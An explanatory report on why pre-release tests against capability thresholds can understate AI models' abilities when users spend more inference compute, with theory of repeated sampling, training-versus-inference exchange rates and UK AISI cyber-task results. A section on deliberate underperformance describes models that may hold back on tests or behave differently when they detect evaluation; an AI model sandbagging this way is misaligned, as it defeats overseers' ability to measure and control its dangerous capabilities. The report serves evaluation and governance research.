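# Capability thresholds and inference budgets: what tests before release can miss

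## What capability thresholds, training-compute caps and inference budgets are

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to break into a company's network without expert help, at which a law, an international agreement or a company's own policy requires safeguards on an AI model or forbids its release. Developers and government bodies test new models against these thresholds before release, in what are called pre-deployment evaluations. The result depends partly on the model and partly on the inference budget, which is the amount of computing, money or time the testers allow for each task. A user who allows more than the testers did may find abilities that the test did not show.

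Suppose a testing team gives a new model two million tokens for each of a set of hacking tasks. (A token is the unit of text that language models read and write and that providers charge for, about three quarters of an English word.) The model fails the hard tasks, the team records it as below the threshold, and the developer releases it. Half a year later, someone gives the unchanged model a hundred million tokens, fifty times the test budget, for one of the tasks it failed, and it succeeds.

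The numbers are made up but close to actual practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, has a standard set of self-contained hacking tasks and stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this cap keeps results comparable between models but makes them understate what the models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that take an expert about fourteen hours.

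### Training, post-training and inference

Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that store what it has learned, when it makes errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model by fine-tuning it on examples of a particular kind of work and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People usually measure the compute for both stages in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out, and compare runs by orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is one OOM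 larger than a run of 10²⁴.

Inference is running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, but the amount the model generates before answering can vary. Inference overlaps somewhat with post-training, since reinforcement learning on reasoning problems consists largely of running the model and scoring its output. The distinction still matters to anyone writing a rule. A cap that counts only pretraining does not limit post-training or inference, which have supplied a growing share of capability gains since the start of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

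### What a token budget buys

A token budget can cover everything a model reads and writes during one attempt at a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counted input, output and reasoning tokens together, and left out only the tokens of a second model that graded some of the answers.

The simplest use of extra tokens is longer reasoning. Current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. With more tokens, they can break a problem into smaller parts or notice an error and start over. McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per model call, while allowing between 5 and 30 million for the whole attempt. A developer's statement that it tested a model at "high reasoning effort" therefore doesn't specify the overall token budget.

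Most of those millions go into longer runs. Testers put the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools such as a command line, keeps a memory and calls the model repeatedly, so that it can try something, read the result and continue. Each call feeds the earlier steps back in as input, which uses up tokens fast. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace the older part with a summary, so that the run could continue past the amount of text the model can take in at once.

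More tokens also allow more attempts. The model can submit an answer, be told it is wrong and submit another (McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run), or the user can start many separate runs. Spending the whole budget on one long run is called serial scaling, and spreading it over many shorter runs is called parallel scaling. A long run gives the model time to correct its mistakes, while many short runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds, which may be all an attacker needs.

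Token budgets in published tests vary widely. The same researchers put the usual budget at 16,000 tokens per question in HealthBench, a medical test; 64,000 per question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions; and about a million per problem in FrontierMath. AISI roughly estimates that agents doing cyber and software work need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and failing one may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens.

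Researchers increasingly draw a capability curve, which plots a model's success rate against its inference budget. Some curves flatten at a point where a larger budget no longer helps noticeably. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The research nonprofit METR (2026) notes that a score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes if the curve flattens early, but is less useful if it does not.

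### Two kinds of line

A training-compute cap is a limit on the FLOP a developer may use to train a model. A developer can calculate the size of a run from the chips and the schedule before the model exists, and an inspector can in principle check the calculation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called training compute the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it can be counted and correlates with ability and risk. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes it as a proxy for capability that can serve as a regulatory trigger. Both works treat compute as a filter for deciding which models get a closer look, as do existing legal thresholds such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act. A cap relies more heavily on this proxy, because it forbids training runs above the limit and tends to let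 those below it proceed with little scrutiny.

A capability threshold concerns the danger itself, so a model has to be tested to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. What counts as dangerous also depends on who is using the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the skill, money and equipment the actor already has, and the model adds missing rungs. In this picture, a rich actor starts higher up the ladder and can also get more rungs from the same model by spending more on inference.

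To compare a model with a capability threshold, testers must choose tasks, prompts, tools, a scaffold and a budget. Their effort to bring out the model's full ability is called elicitation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts scaffolding, tool use and fine-tuning as elicitation in its own policy. Testing is always limited, so "below the threshold" means only that the model was below it at the budget and with the setup tested.

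Tests can also overstate a model's ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) attributes this to developers training on tasks much like the benchmarks, and to benchmarks leaving out the mess of real work. It adds that scores can be too low, because full elicitation is expensive and runs stall on refusals or technical failures unrelated to ability. A larger inference budget solves only some of these problems, and a high score at 100 million tokens in a clean test environment does not show that the model could successfully attack a defended network.

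### How a cap on pretraining and a single test can miss later ability

Now put the two lines into one agreement, which caps pretraining, requires a test before release and is silent about everything afterwards.

1. The developer trains a model that stays under the cap. The cap holds down what the model learns in pretraining and has no bearing on how anyone runs it later.
2. Testers run the model at some budget and find it below the threshold. They have measured one stretch of the capability curve, which may still be rising where they stopped.
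3. Users run the released model at whatever budget they can pay for. If the curve crosses the threshold beyond the tested stretch, the model is now dangerous in their hands, and nobody has broken a rule.

This can happen only if performance keeps rising past the test budget and reaches the threshold at a price somebody will pay. In simulated attacks on networks, AISI found that models got further as the budget grew from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no plateau, and that operators did not need technical sophistication to get the gain. A training-compute cap may make the problem worse, because a developer who cannot train a larger model has a strong reason to make the permitted one better at using inference.

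In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference is equivalent to 0.7 of an OOM of extra pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ (four times 0.7 is 2.8, close to three). Ord also explained why it would be awkward to include inference in a training-compute threshold. The threshold would no longer classify models as dangerous or harmless but would have to classify their uses, which vary by customer. He expected these problems to "derail" governance by training compute, though GovAI's version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, has the milder "potentially undermine".

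The milder wording looks right. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares released models and finds nearly the same exchange rate as Ord, about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training saved. But the gains from more inference flattened out in every period he studied, although the budget at which scores peaked mostly grew over time. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given inference budget. The dispute is therefore more about how far the exchange rate holds than about the rate itself. His data are weakest on this question where the capabilities are most dangerous, because they come largely from exam-style benchmarks, while AISI's long simulated attacks showed no plateau. He wrote the paper on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose own draft agreement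 would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and also limit post-training.

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, calls the testing half of the problem "evaluation staleness". Its example of the other half is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which matched the results of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, well under the EU's training-compute threshold. Since o1 also reasons at length before it answers, the match shows that such a threshold can miss a capable model, but not that inference compute alone made a weak model capable.

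### From o1 to runs that last weeks

The idea that a fixed model does better with more computation per problem predates current products. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), lecture slides by an OpenAI researcher, cites Minerva, an earlier language model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when researchers sampled many answers and took the most common one. The gains stopped before 100 samples.

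The dependence became public for general-purpose models when OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a competition mathematics exam, rose with the computing spent on reinforcement learning and with the computing spent per question. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000. The rise from 12% to 74% reflects both new training and longer reasoning, while the rise from 74% to 93% came from giving the same weights a larger budget. Similarly, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get, and 362, above the gold medal line, with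 10,000.

Inference budgets then grew quickly. In Brown's summary, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model for hours, and today's scaffolds for days or weeks. An early essay, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, argued that the expense offered some protection. A single puzzle cost about $3,000 at o3's highest setting, so a terrorist group with a stolen model could hardly afford to get much out of it. That protection has since weakened. AISI reported in 2026 that attempts at its hacking tasks, with 50 million tokens allowed for each, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost around $1,200. Brown roughly estimates that safety tests usually cost under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. His *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*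 therefore proposes that developers' safety frameworks take realistic high-compute use into account.

### Fine-tuning after release and deliberate underperformance

Two other things can make a test result too low, and the remedies for them differ. The first is further training. Anyone who has a model's weights, or access to a service that adjusts them, can fine-tune it after the test, and the developer may continue training it. OpenAI's extra programming training raised o1's rating on the competition site Codeforces from 1,673 to 1,807. AISI's results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved when AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model, which became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Further training changes the weights, and a rule can require a new test whenever that happens. A larger inference budget leaves the weights unchanged,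 so it would not trigger such a rule.

The second is a model that holds back, which researchers often call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a behavioural test gives a lower bound on a model's ability, but gives an upper bound only if the model cooperates. It predicts that giving a concealing model a larger token budget will not improve detection, though giving the evaluator a larger budget may. This prediction has not yet been tested directly. If it holds, a flat capability curve could mean either that the model has reached a real plateau or that it is not trying, and extending the curve to larger budgets will not show which.

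## Theory of how extra samples and longer reasoning raise success

A larger inference budget can allow more attempts at a task or one longer attempt, and these raise success for different reasons. The effect of repeated attempts is easier to analyze because a short formula describes it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on any one attempt. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

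1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 500 give 99%. For any small p, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance and three times as many give about 95%. A model that solves a task once in 10,000 tries on average will therefore probably solve it for someone who can pay for 10,000 tries.

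A tester with a small budget will usually miss a capability that succeeds on only 1% of attempts, since ten attempts will all fail about nine times out of ten. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, and a hundred rule out only rates above about 3%.

If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, a user who stops at the first success needs 1/p attempts on average and pays C/p. METR lists this quantity, called cost-of-pass, among its measures of ability. AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 on average, so a task of that kind with p = 1% would cost about $1,000 per success. Noam Brown of OpenAI estimates that a state could easily spend $10 million, which would pay for a million attempts at that price. That many attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success on a task the model solves once in a million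 tries.

A weaker model can also be the better buy if it costs less per success. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested three models on 300 real software bugs. One attempt per bug solved 24.0% of them with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51. Five attempts per bug with the weaker DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% for $10.80.

### Independence, and a way to recognise the right answer

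The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Separate runs of one model from the same starting point satisfy this almost by construction, since each run makes its own random choices. Attempts are not independent when earlier ones change how the target responds. A login page that locks after five wrong passwords, or a defender who notices the third intrusion, lowers p for every later attempt. Earlier attempts can also help later ones. Brown and colleagues kept their attempts fully isolated, but expected better results if later attempts could read earlier ones along with feedback on what went wrong.

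Extra sampling also needs a person or program that can identify a correct sample. Brown and colleagues separate coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one sample is correct, from precision, how often one can find the correct sample among the others. A proof-checking program can identify a correct formal proof immediately, and a suite of tests can identify correct code reasonably well, so in those settings coverage turns directly into success. With 250 attempts instead of one, the DeepSeek model solved 56% of the software bugs, up from 15.9%.

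Mathematics word problems have no such checker, and accuracy on them stopped improving early. When the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered competition problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers tried three ways to choose one answer per problem without knowing which was right: taking the most common answer, taking the answer that a separate model scored highest, and combining the two. The largest improvement from any of these over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Their paper says in one place that the gains level off at about 100 samples, and in another at several hundred. Voting levels off because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples never becomes the most common one.

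The selection method causes this plateau, and a better method can raise it. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions to easier problems, all with correct final answers, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely got right. A good enough judge would therefore have had valid reasoning to look for. OpenAI's results for o1 also suggest that better selection helps, since a learned scoring function choosing among 1,000 answers did better than a vote among 64.

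Automatic checkers make mistakes, and heavy sampling magnifies their effect. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 1% of attempts, and the tests wrongly accept 1% of the incorrect ones. About half of the programs that pass are then wrong. If the model is right in only 0.1% of attempts, about ten in eleven are wrong. Tests can also reject correct programs. In one set of programming problems that Brown and colleagues used, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

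Both conditions affect which dangerous abilities a larger budget can bring out. An attacker who tries to break into a computer usually knows whether the attempt worked. Someone who asks for a laboratory protocol may need weeks of bench work to find out whether the answer was right, and so gains much less from a thousand answers.

### Why a whole set of tasks improves smoothly

Under the formula, success on a single task stays near zero until n approaches 1/p, then climbs to near certainty as n increases by about a factor of ten. Published capability curves rise much more gradually because they average over tasks whose values of p differ greatly.

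The effect appears in an invented set of just four tasks, each ten times harder than the one before.

| Attempts | p = 50% | p = 5% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.8% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts raises the average success rate across tasks by 22 to 25 percentage points, or about seven points per doubling. This log-linear scaling comes entirely from the spread of task difficulty, because as success on one task approaches certainty, success on the next harder task starts to rise.

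A model's average success rate on a single attempt does not determine how much its score rises with more attempts. If a model scores 1% on a benchmark because it solves each task 1% of the time, 100 attempts per task raise the score to about 63%. If it scores 1% because it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, more attempts leave the score at 1%.

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that coverage often grew almost log-linearly over several orders of magnitude. They fitted the curves with what they call an exponentiated power law, which can be written as

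−ln(average success) ≈ a × n⁻ᵇ

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. When success is already high, the left-hand side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved, so b sets how quickly that share shrinks. With b = 1, doubling the attempts halves it. With b = 0.3, halving it takes ten times the attempts. The fit is looser than the laws that relate training compute to a model's error, and on a set of formal proofs one model strayed visibly from it.

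Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law here is odd at first sight. For a single task, the left-hand side is approximately (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power of n. Using Brown and colleagues' data on 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that every problem followed the exponential while the average followed the power law. They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the number of tasks with success rate near p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero.

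The case b = 1 can be worked by hand if p, the chance of success per attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all n attempts fail is then the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). On average, a tenth of the tasks remain unsolved after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99. The chance of failure on any single task falls exponentially with n, but the average falls more slowly because there are always harder tasks, with p closer to 0.

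At large budgets, the curve depends on the tasks with the smallest p, and a short test records only failures on those tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a partial remedy. The tester counts successes on each task, fits a distribution of p to the counts, including tasks with no successes, and calculates the rest of the curve from the formula instead of extending the observed curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, this gave errors about ten times smaller than fitting a line to the curve, which is equivalent to needing 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples.

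The method still has to assume a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution, where p might be zero or effectively zero. Brown and colleagues also encountered this on a set of programming-contest problems. With 10,000 samples, the smallest Gemma model's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, but all eight Pythia models solved nothing. The researchers suspected that the Pythia models had seen less code in training.

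### What a long run can reach that many short ones cannot

The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. If the limit on each attempt is shorter than the task, p is zero, and so is the chance of success for every n. An agent that needs 50 steps to get through a network but is cut off after 30 will fail however many times it tries. It might succeed if the same tokens were spent on fewer, longer attempts.

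Longer reasoning can help even when a shorter attempt could in principle finish the task. Suppose the task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the attempt. The chance of a clean run is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000, so repeating full attempts until one succeeds takes about 3.5 million steps on average. If the model can instead detect and redo each failed step, each step takes 1.25 tries on average, and the whole task takes about 63 steps. Redoing failed steps takes less than 1/50,000 as many steps because it keeps partial progress, while a fresh attempt starts over.

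The saving from longer reasoning depends on the model detecting its errors. If it misreads the task at the start and never corrects the mistake, a longer run builds on that mistake, and a fresh attempt has a better chance of success. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, list other obstacles to long reasoning, including limits on how much text a model can take in and difficulty keeping track of it. They also describe mixed strategies such as tree-of-thought, in which a model branches into several lines of reasoning and continues the promising ones.

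Cost per success gives a rule of thumb for choosing between longer attempts and more attempts. Doubling the length of an attempt doubles C, so it lowers the cost per success if it more than doubles p. On a task where p rises steeply with length, a user should lengthen attempts until another doubling would no longer lower the cost per success, and only then run more of them.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues build a mathematical model of this choice. They treat reasoning as a partly random walk across a network of skills learned in training, and derive formulas for success and cost under several strategies. In their account, step-by-step reasoning can let a model solve tasks on which making it larger had stopped helping, because the walk combines skills that the model already has but cannot use in one go. The theory reproduces several patterns that researchers had already observed, including accuracy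 that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but this is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

Serial work also makes capability curves harder to measure. A tester can run one long attempt and record the score along the way, or make separate attempts at each budget. METR observes that these methods give the same results only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on the budget it expects. An agent may plan differently for a larger budget, as a person would with a week instead of a day. The score ten million tokens into a longer run could therefore differ from the score of an agent told at the start that it had ten million tokens.

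### Trading training compute for inference compute

If more inference and more training both raise success, some amount of one should be able to replace some amount of the other. Brown and colleagues saw a version of this within families of models. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples, the curves for larger and smaller models in the same family had nearly the same shape but were shifted horizontally. A smaller model therefore needed roughly a fixed multiple of the larger model's samples to reach the same coverage.

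In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) tried to estimate how much training compute each of five techniques could save at equal performance. The techniques included repeated sampling and the tree search that game-playing programs use. Their estimates for language models varied by type of task. The last column below is calculated from the others by division.

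| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training saved | Training OOMs saved per OOM of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no particular facts or narrow skills | 1–2 OOM | about 1 OOM | 0.5–1 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 2–3 OOM | about 2 OOM | 0.7–1 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap parallel attempts | 5–6 OOM | 3–4 OOM | 0.5–0.8 |

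They had seen the last kind only in coding and formal mathematics, but thought hacking and chip design were plausible further cases. They had low confidence in that row. It extends a fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and the gains from sampling ran out on an easier mathematics benchmark. For the other cases, they expected combinations of techniques to save at most two to three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise describes the exchange as working only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

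Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that companies serving millions of users have a reason to keep inference per answer low, so the public version of a model runs near the low end of its possible inference budget. Anyone who needs only a few answers can use more inference on each and get much greater capability from the same weights. They suggested that evaluators test models with large inference budgets to see which capabilities would become widely available later.

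### Ord's rule and his case against training-compute thresholds

Toby Ord compressed this kind of evidence into one line in February 2025. In the Forethought essay he wrote that, on current margins, one order of magnitude of extra inference often does as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pretraining, citing Villalobos and Atkinson and earlier work on board games. Taking a value inside that range gives his rule:

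effective OOMs = pretraining OOMs + 0.7 × inference OOMs

In his example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference, the exponents add up to 24 + 2.8 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which he rounds to 10²⁷. By the same rule, the model would match the EU's 10²⁵ threshold at about 27 times the usual inference, and the 10²⁶ threshold in the former US executive order at about 700 times.

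The answer is sensitive to the 0.7 figure. At 0.5, the low end of Ord's range, four orders of magnitude more inference bring the model to 10²⁶. At 1, the high end, they bring it to 10²⁸, which is a hundred times higher.

Training-compute thresholds are meant to identify the few systems that might be dangerous. Ord wrote that using more inference to raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it "threatens to break this entire approach". He expected trouble to begin with a small number of important tasks, because a user who cares about one task can afford to multiply inference by perhaps 100,000, which nobody could afford across all uses.

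A calculation in the essay's appendix shows why such a multiplier is feasible. For a model of roughly GPT-4's size, Ord assumes 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Compute is roughly the number of parameters times the number of tokens in both training and use, so users must ask ten billion questions before use takes as much compute as pretraining did. A user could therefore use trillions of tokens on a single question before the total changed noticeably. Ord offered his multiplier of 100,000 as extreme, but applied to a 1,000-token answer it comes to 100 million tokens, which has since become the top budget in AISI's simulated attacks. The match is loose, since an agent's budget also counts text that it rereads at every step.

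Ord cautioned that many techniques for using inference reached a ceiling beyond which more inference did not help, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference might waste most of it. Raising the ceiling took research, which he thought was moving fast. He pointed to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times the compute of o1-mini. But o3 and o1-mini are different models with different training, so the comparison does not show how much a single model can improve with more inference.

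The GovAI version of October 2025 gives more weight to the caveat. Ord drops the formula and says instead that ten times the inference can match three to ten times the pretraining, with gains often levelling off after a few orders of magnitude. He adds that heavily trained models also benefit from inference and will probably remain the most capable, so a weaker link between training compute and danger does not by itself mean abandoning the thresholds. But he also says that someone who steals a model for a few tasks, such as getting information on chemical or biological weapons, can afford heavy inference on each, so more models become good enough for that purpose.

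### Where one exchange rate stops working

Ord's rule applies a single rate, 0.7, to every task. The 2023 estimates roughly support this, because 0.7 falls at or inside their range for all three kinds of task. But the rate can vary within one kind of task. In the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found that at low levels of play it took slightly more than 1.6 OOMs of extra search to save one OOM of training. Near perfect play, 1.1 OOMs of search saved 1.6 OOMs of training. In the terms of Ord's rule, the rate rose from about 0.6 to about 1.5. Some tasks have a rate close to zero. If success depends on a fact that the model never learned and cannot look up, longer reasoning will not supply it.

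Ord expected the largest gains on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that take people a long time, which describes much of hacking but little of recalling facts. A threshold based on an average rate would overstate the danger from some abilities and understate it from others.

The rule's lack of a limit matters more than its rate, because as written it lets any model reach any level with enough inference. Suppose instead that inference can replace only as much training as the table above allows. For most language tasks the ceiling is about one OOM, so a 10²⁴ FLOP model stops at about 10²⁵ however much inference it uses. For reasoning tasks it stops at about 10²⁶. It can reach Ord's 10²⁶·⁸ only on tasks where checking answers takes little compute, and Villalobos and Atkinson trusted their estimate for those tasks least. Ruiloba Portilla's later comparison of released models found plateaus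 in every period, which also supports some ceiling.

The rule also assumes that extra training only reduces the inference needed to get the same results. If so, each new model's capability curve would be the old one shifted left, as Brown and colleagues found for repeated sampling within a model family, and an old model could always catch up with a large enough budget. But METR sees some reason to think that new generations differ more at high budgets than at low ones, and reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached with any budget. For such tasks no exchange rate applies, whether 0.7 or another number, because no amount of inference makes up the difference.

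However, the 2023 ceilings predate models trained to reason at length. Villalobos and Atkinson did not have enough data to estimate the range for chain-of-thought reasoning, and their figures for repeated sampling come from systems that did not use feedback between attempts. Reinforcement learning has since taught models to check their work and continue for millions of tokens. Ord's rule leaves out this training because, in his scenario, it takes little compute compared with the inference it makes useful. But the training largely determines how many orders of magnitude of inference a model can use before its performance plateaus.

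## Controlled experiments on cyber tasks

Researchers have measured the effect of inference budgets on hacking more thoroughly than on any other dangerous ability, partly because hacking is easy to score. A tester can build a vulnerable computer system in a closed environment, hide a string (a flag) inside it, and have a program check whether the model found the flag. Human hacking competitions use the same format, known as capture the flag, so testers can also compare a model's results with the time a human expert needs.

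Extra budget is also unusually useful on cyber tasks, because an agent usually gets immediate feedback on whether a step worked. AISI found that gains from larger budgets seem strongest where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, and thinks they may be weaker where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. Results from cyber tasks may therefore not hold for other dangerous abilities.

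### The AISI and Irregular study

Small test budgets were reasonable until late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 on work with the security firm Irregular, reports that many earlier models plateaued quickly because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Larger budgets therefore mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular wanted to know whether this was still true.

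AISI and Irregular each ran part of their own private set of cyber tasks on models from November 2025 and on earlier models. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times its standard cap. Irregular instead allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and reads the result. Both used compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of a long run.

Success rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones kept gaining at budgets where the older ones gained little. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Overall, the relationship between budget and success was roughly log-linear. AISI concluded that recent models can make productive use of 10 to 50 times the field's usual budgets. Irregular's runs were affordable, averaging under $1 on easy tasks and up to $20 on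 medium and most hard ones, though a few hard tasks cost nearly $100 per run.

AISI warned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. The 8% probably represents a handful of tasks, since AISI's whole suite has fewer than a hundred. The tasks are private, which makes it less likely that they appeared in the models' training data but prevents outsiders from rerunning the study.

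AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. Older and newer models gained different amounts in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the models matter. But the testers added compaction themselves, and anyone can add something similar to a model after its release. If a better scaffold lets an old model use a budget it previously wasted, the model's test result goes out of date even though its weights have not changed.

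McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, later plotted success rate against token budget for ten models on 71 of AISI's tasks, with five runs per task. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. However, the test for "still improving" is lenient, requiring only that success over the last doubling of the budget rise at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Newer models therefore differed from older ones in degree, solving more of the tasks, solving them more consistently and using fewer output tokens on the ones they solved. The first two gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

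### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

In its mid-2026 follow-up, AISI compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person needs. It took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found the cheapest successful run by any agent on each one. Using the cheapest run removes much of the waste from wandering and false starts. The tokens needed rose with human time according to a power law:

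tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

If k is 1, an agent uses twice as many tokens on a task that takes a person twice as long. If k is 0.7, it uses about 1.6 times as many.

AISI's simulated corporate network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, which gives a rough rate of 1.5 million tokens per human hour. At that rate, with k equal to 1, a cap of 2.5 million tokens is enough for tasks that take a human up to about an hour and forty minutes, and a cap of 50 million is enough for tasks of up to about 33 hours. An agent that works at this rate runs out of tokens on anything longer, however capable it is. The smaller cap doesn't affect a ten-minute task, so it causes failures only on the long tasks, which resemble real attacks most closely.

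A second explanation for log-linear curves, besides the spread in success rates per attempt, is that tasks differ in length, and each larger budget is enough for somewhat longer ones.

The relation between human time and tokens is loose, and AISI's figures for it do not fit together well. Its rule of thumb (thousands of tokens for a minute's task, millions for an hour's, billions for a week's) implies a thousandfold increase between a minute and an hour, but with k at 1.0 the increase would be sixtyfold. At 1.5 million tokens per hour, a 40-hour week of work would need about 60 million tokens, far short of billions. The fitted exponent is the better guide because it is based on data, but it may be too low. The data include only tasks that some agent solved within its budget, so the tasks that need the most tokens are missing, which would flatten the slope.

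The number of tokens needed per human hour of work can also fall quickly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's narrow tasks of eight human hours or more, on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token cap. It therefore used at most about 300,000 tokens per human hour, a fifth of the rate on the simulated network. For this model, tests under the standard cap missed little capability on the narrow tasks. AISI expects that the minimum may change as models improve.

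### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI summarises results on its narrow tasks as an 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes an expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. The follow-up recalculated horizons for a range of token budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million, and the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

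Both horizons grew six- or sevenfold with twenty times the tokens. If agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, and the relation between tokens and human time held, the horizons should have grown at least twentyfold. Something else must be stopping agents on the longer tasks, such as an early mistake they never find. This fits METR's view that on most tasks today an agent's score levels off sooner than a person's as spending rises.

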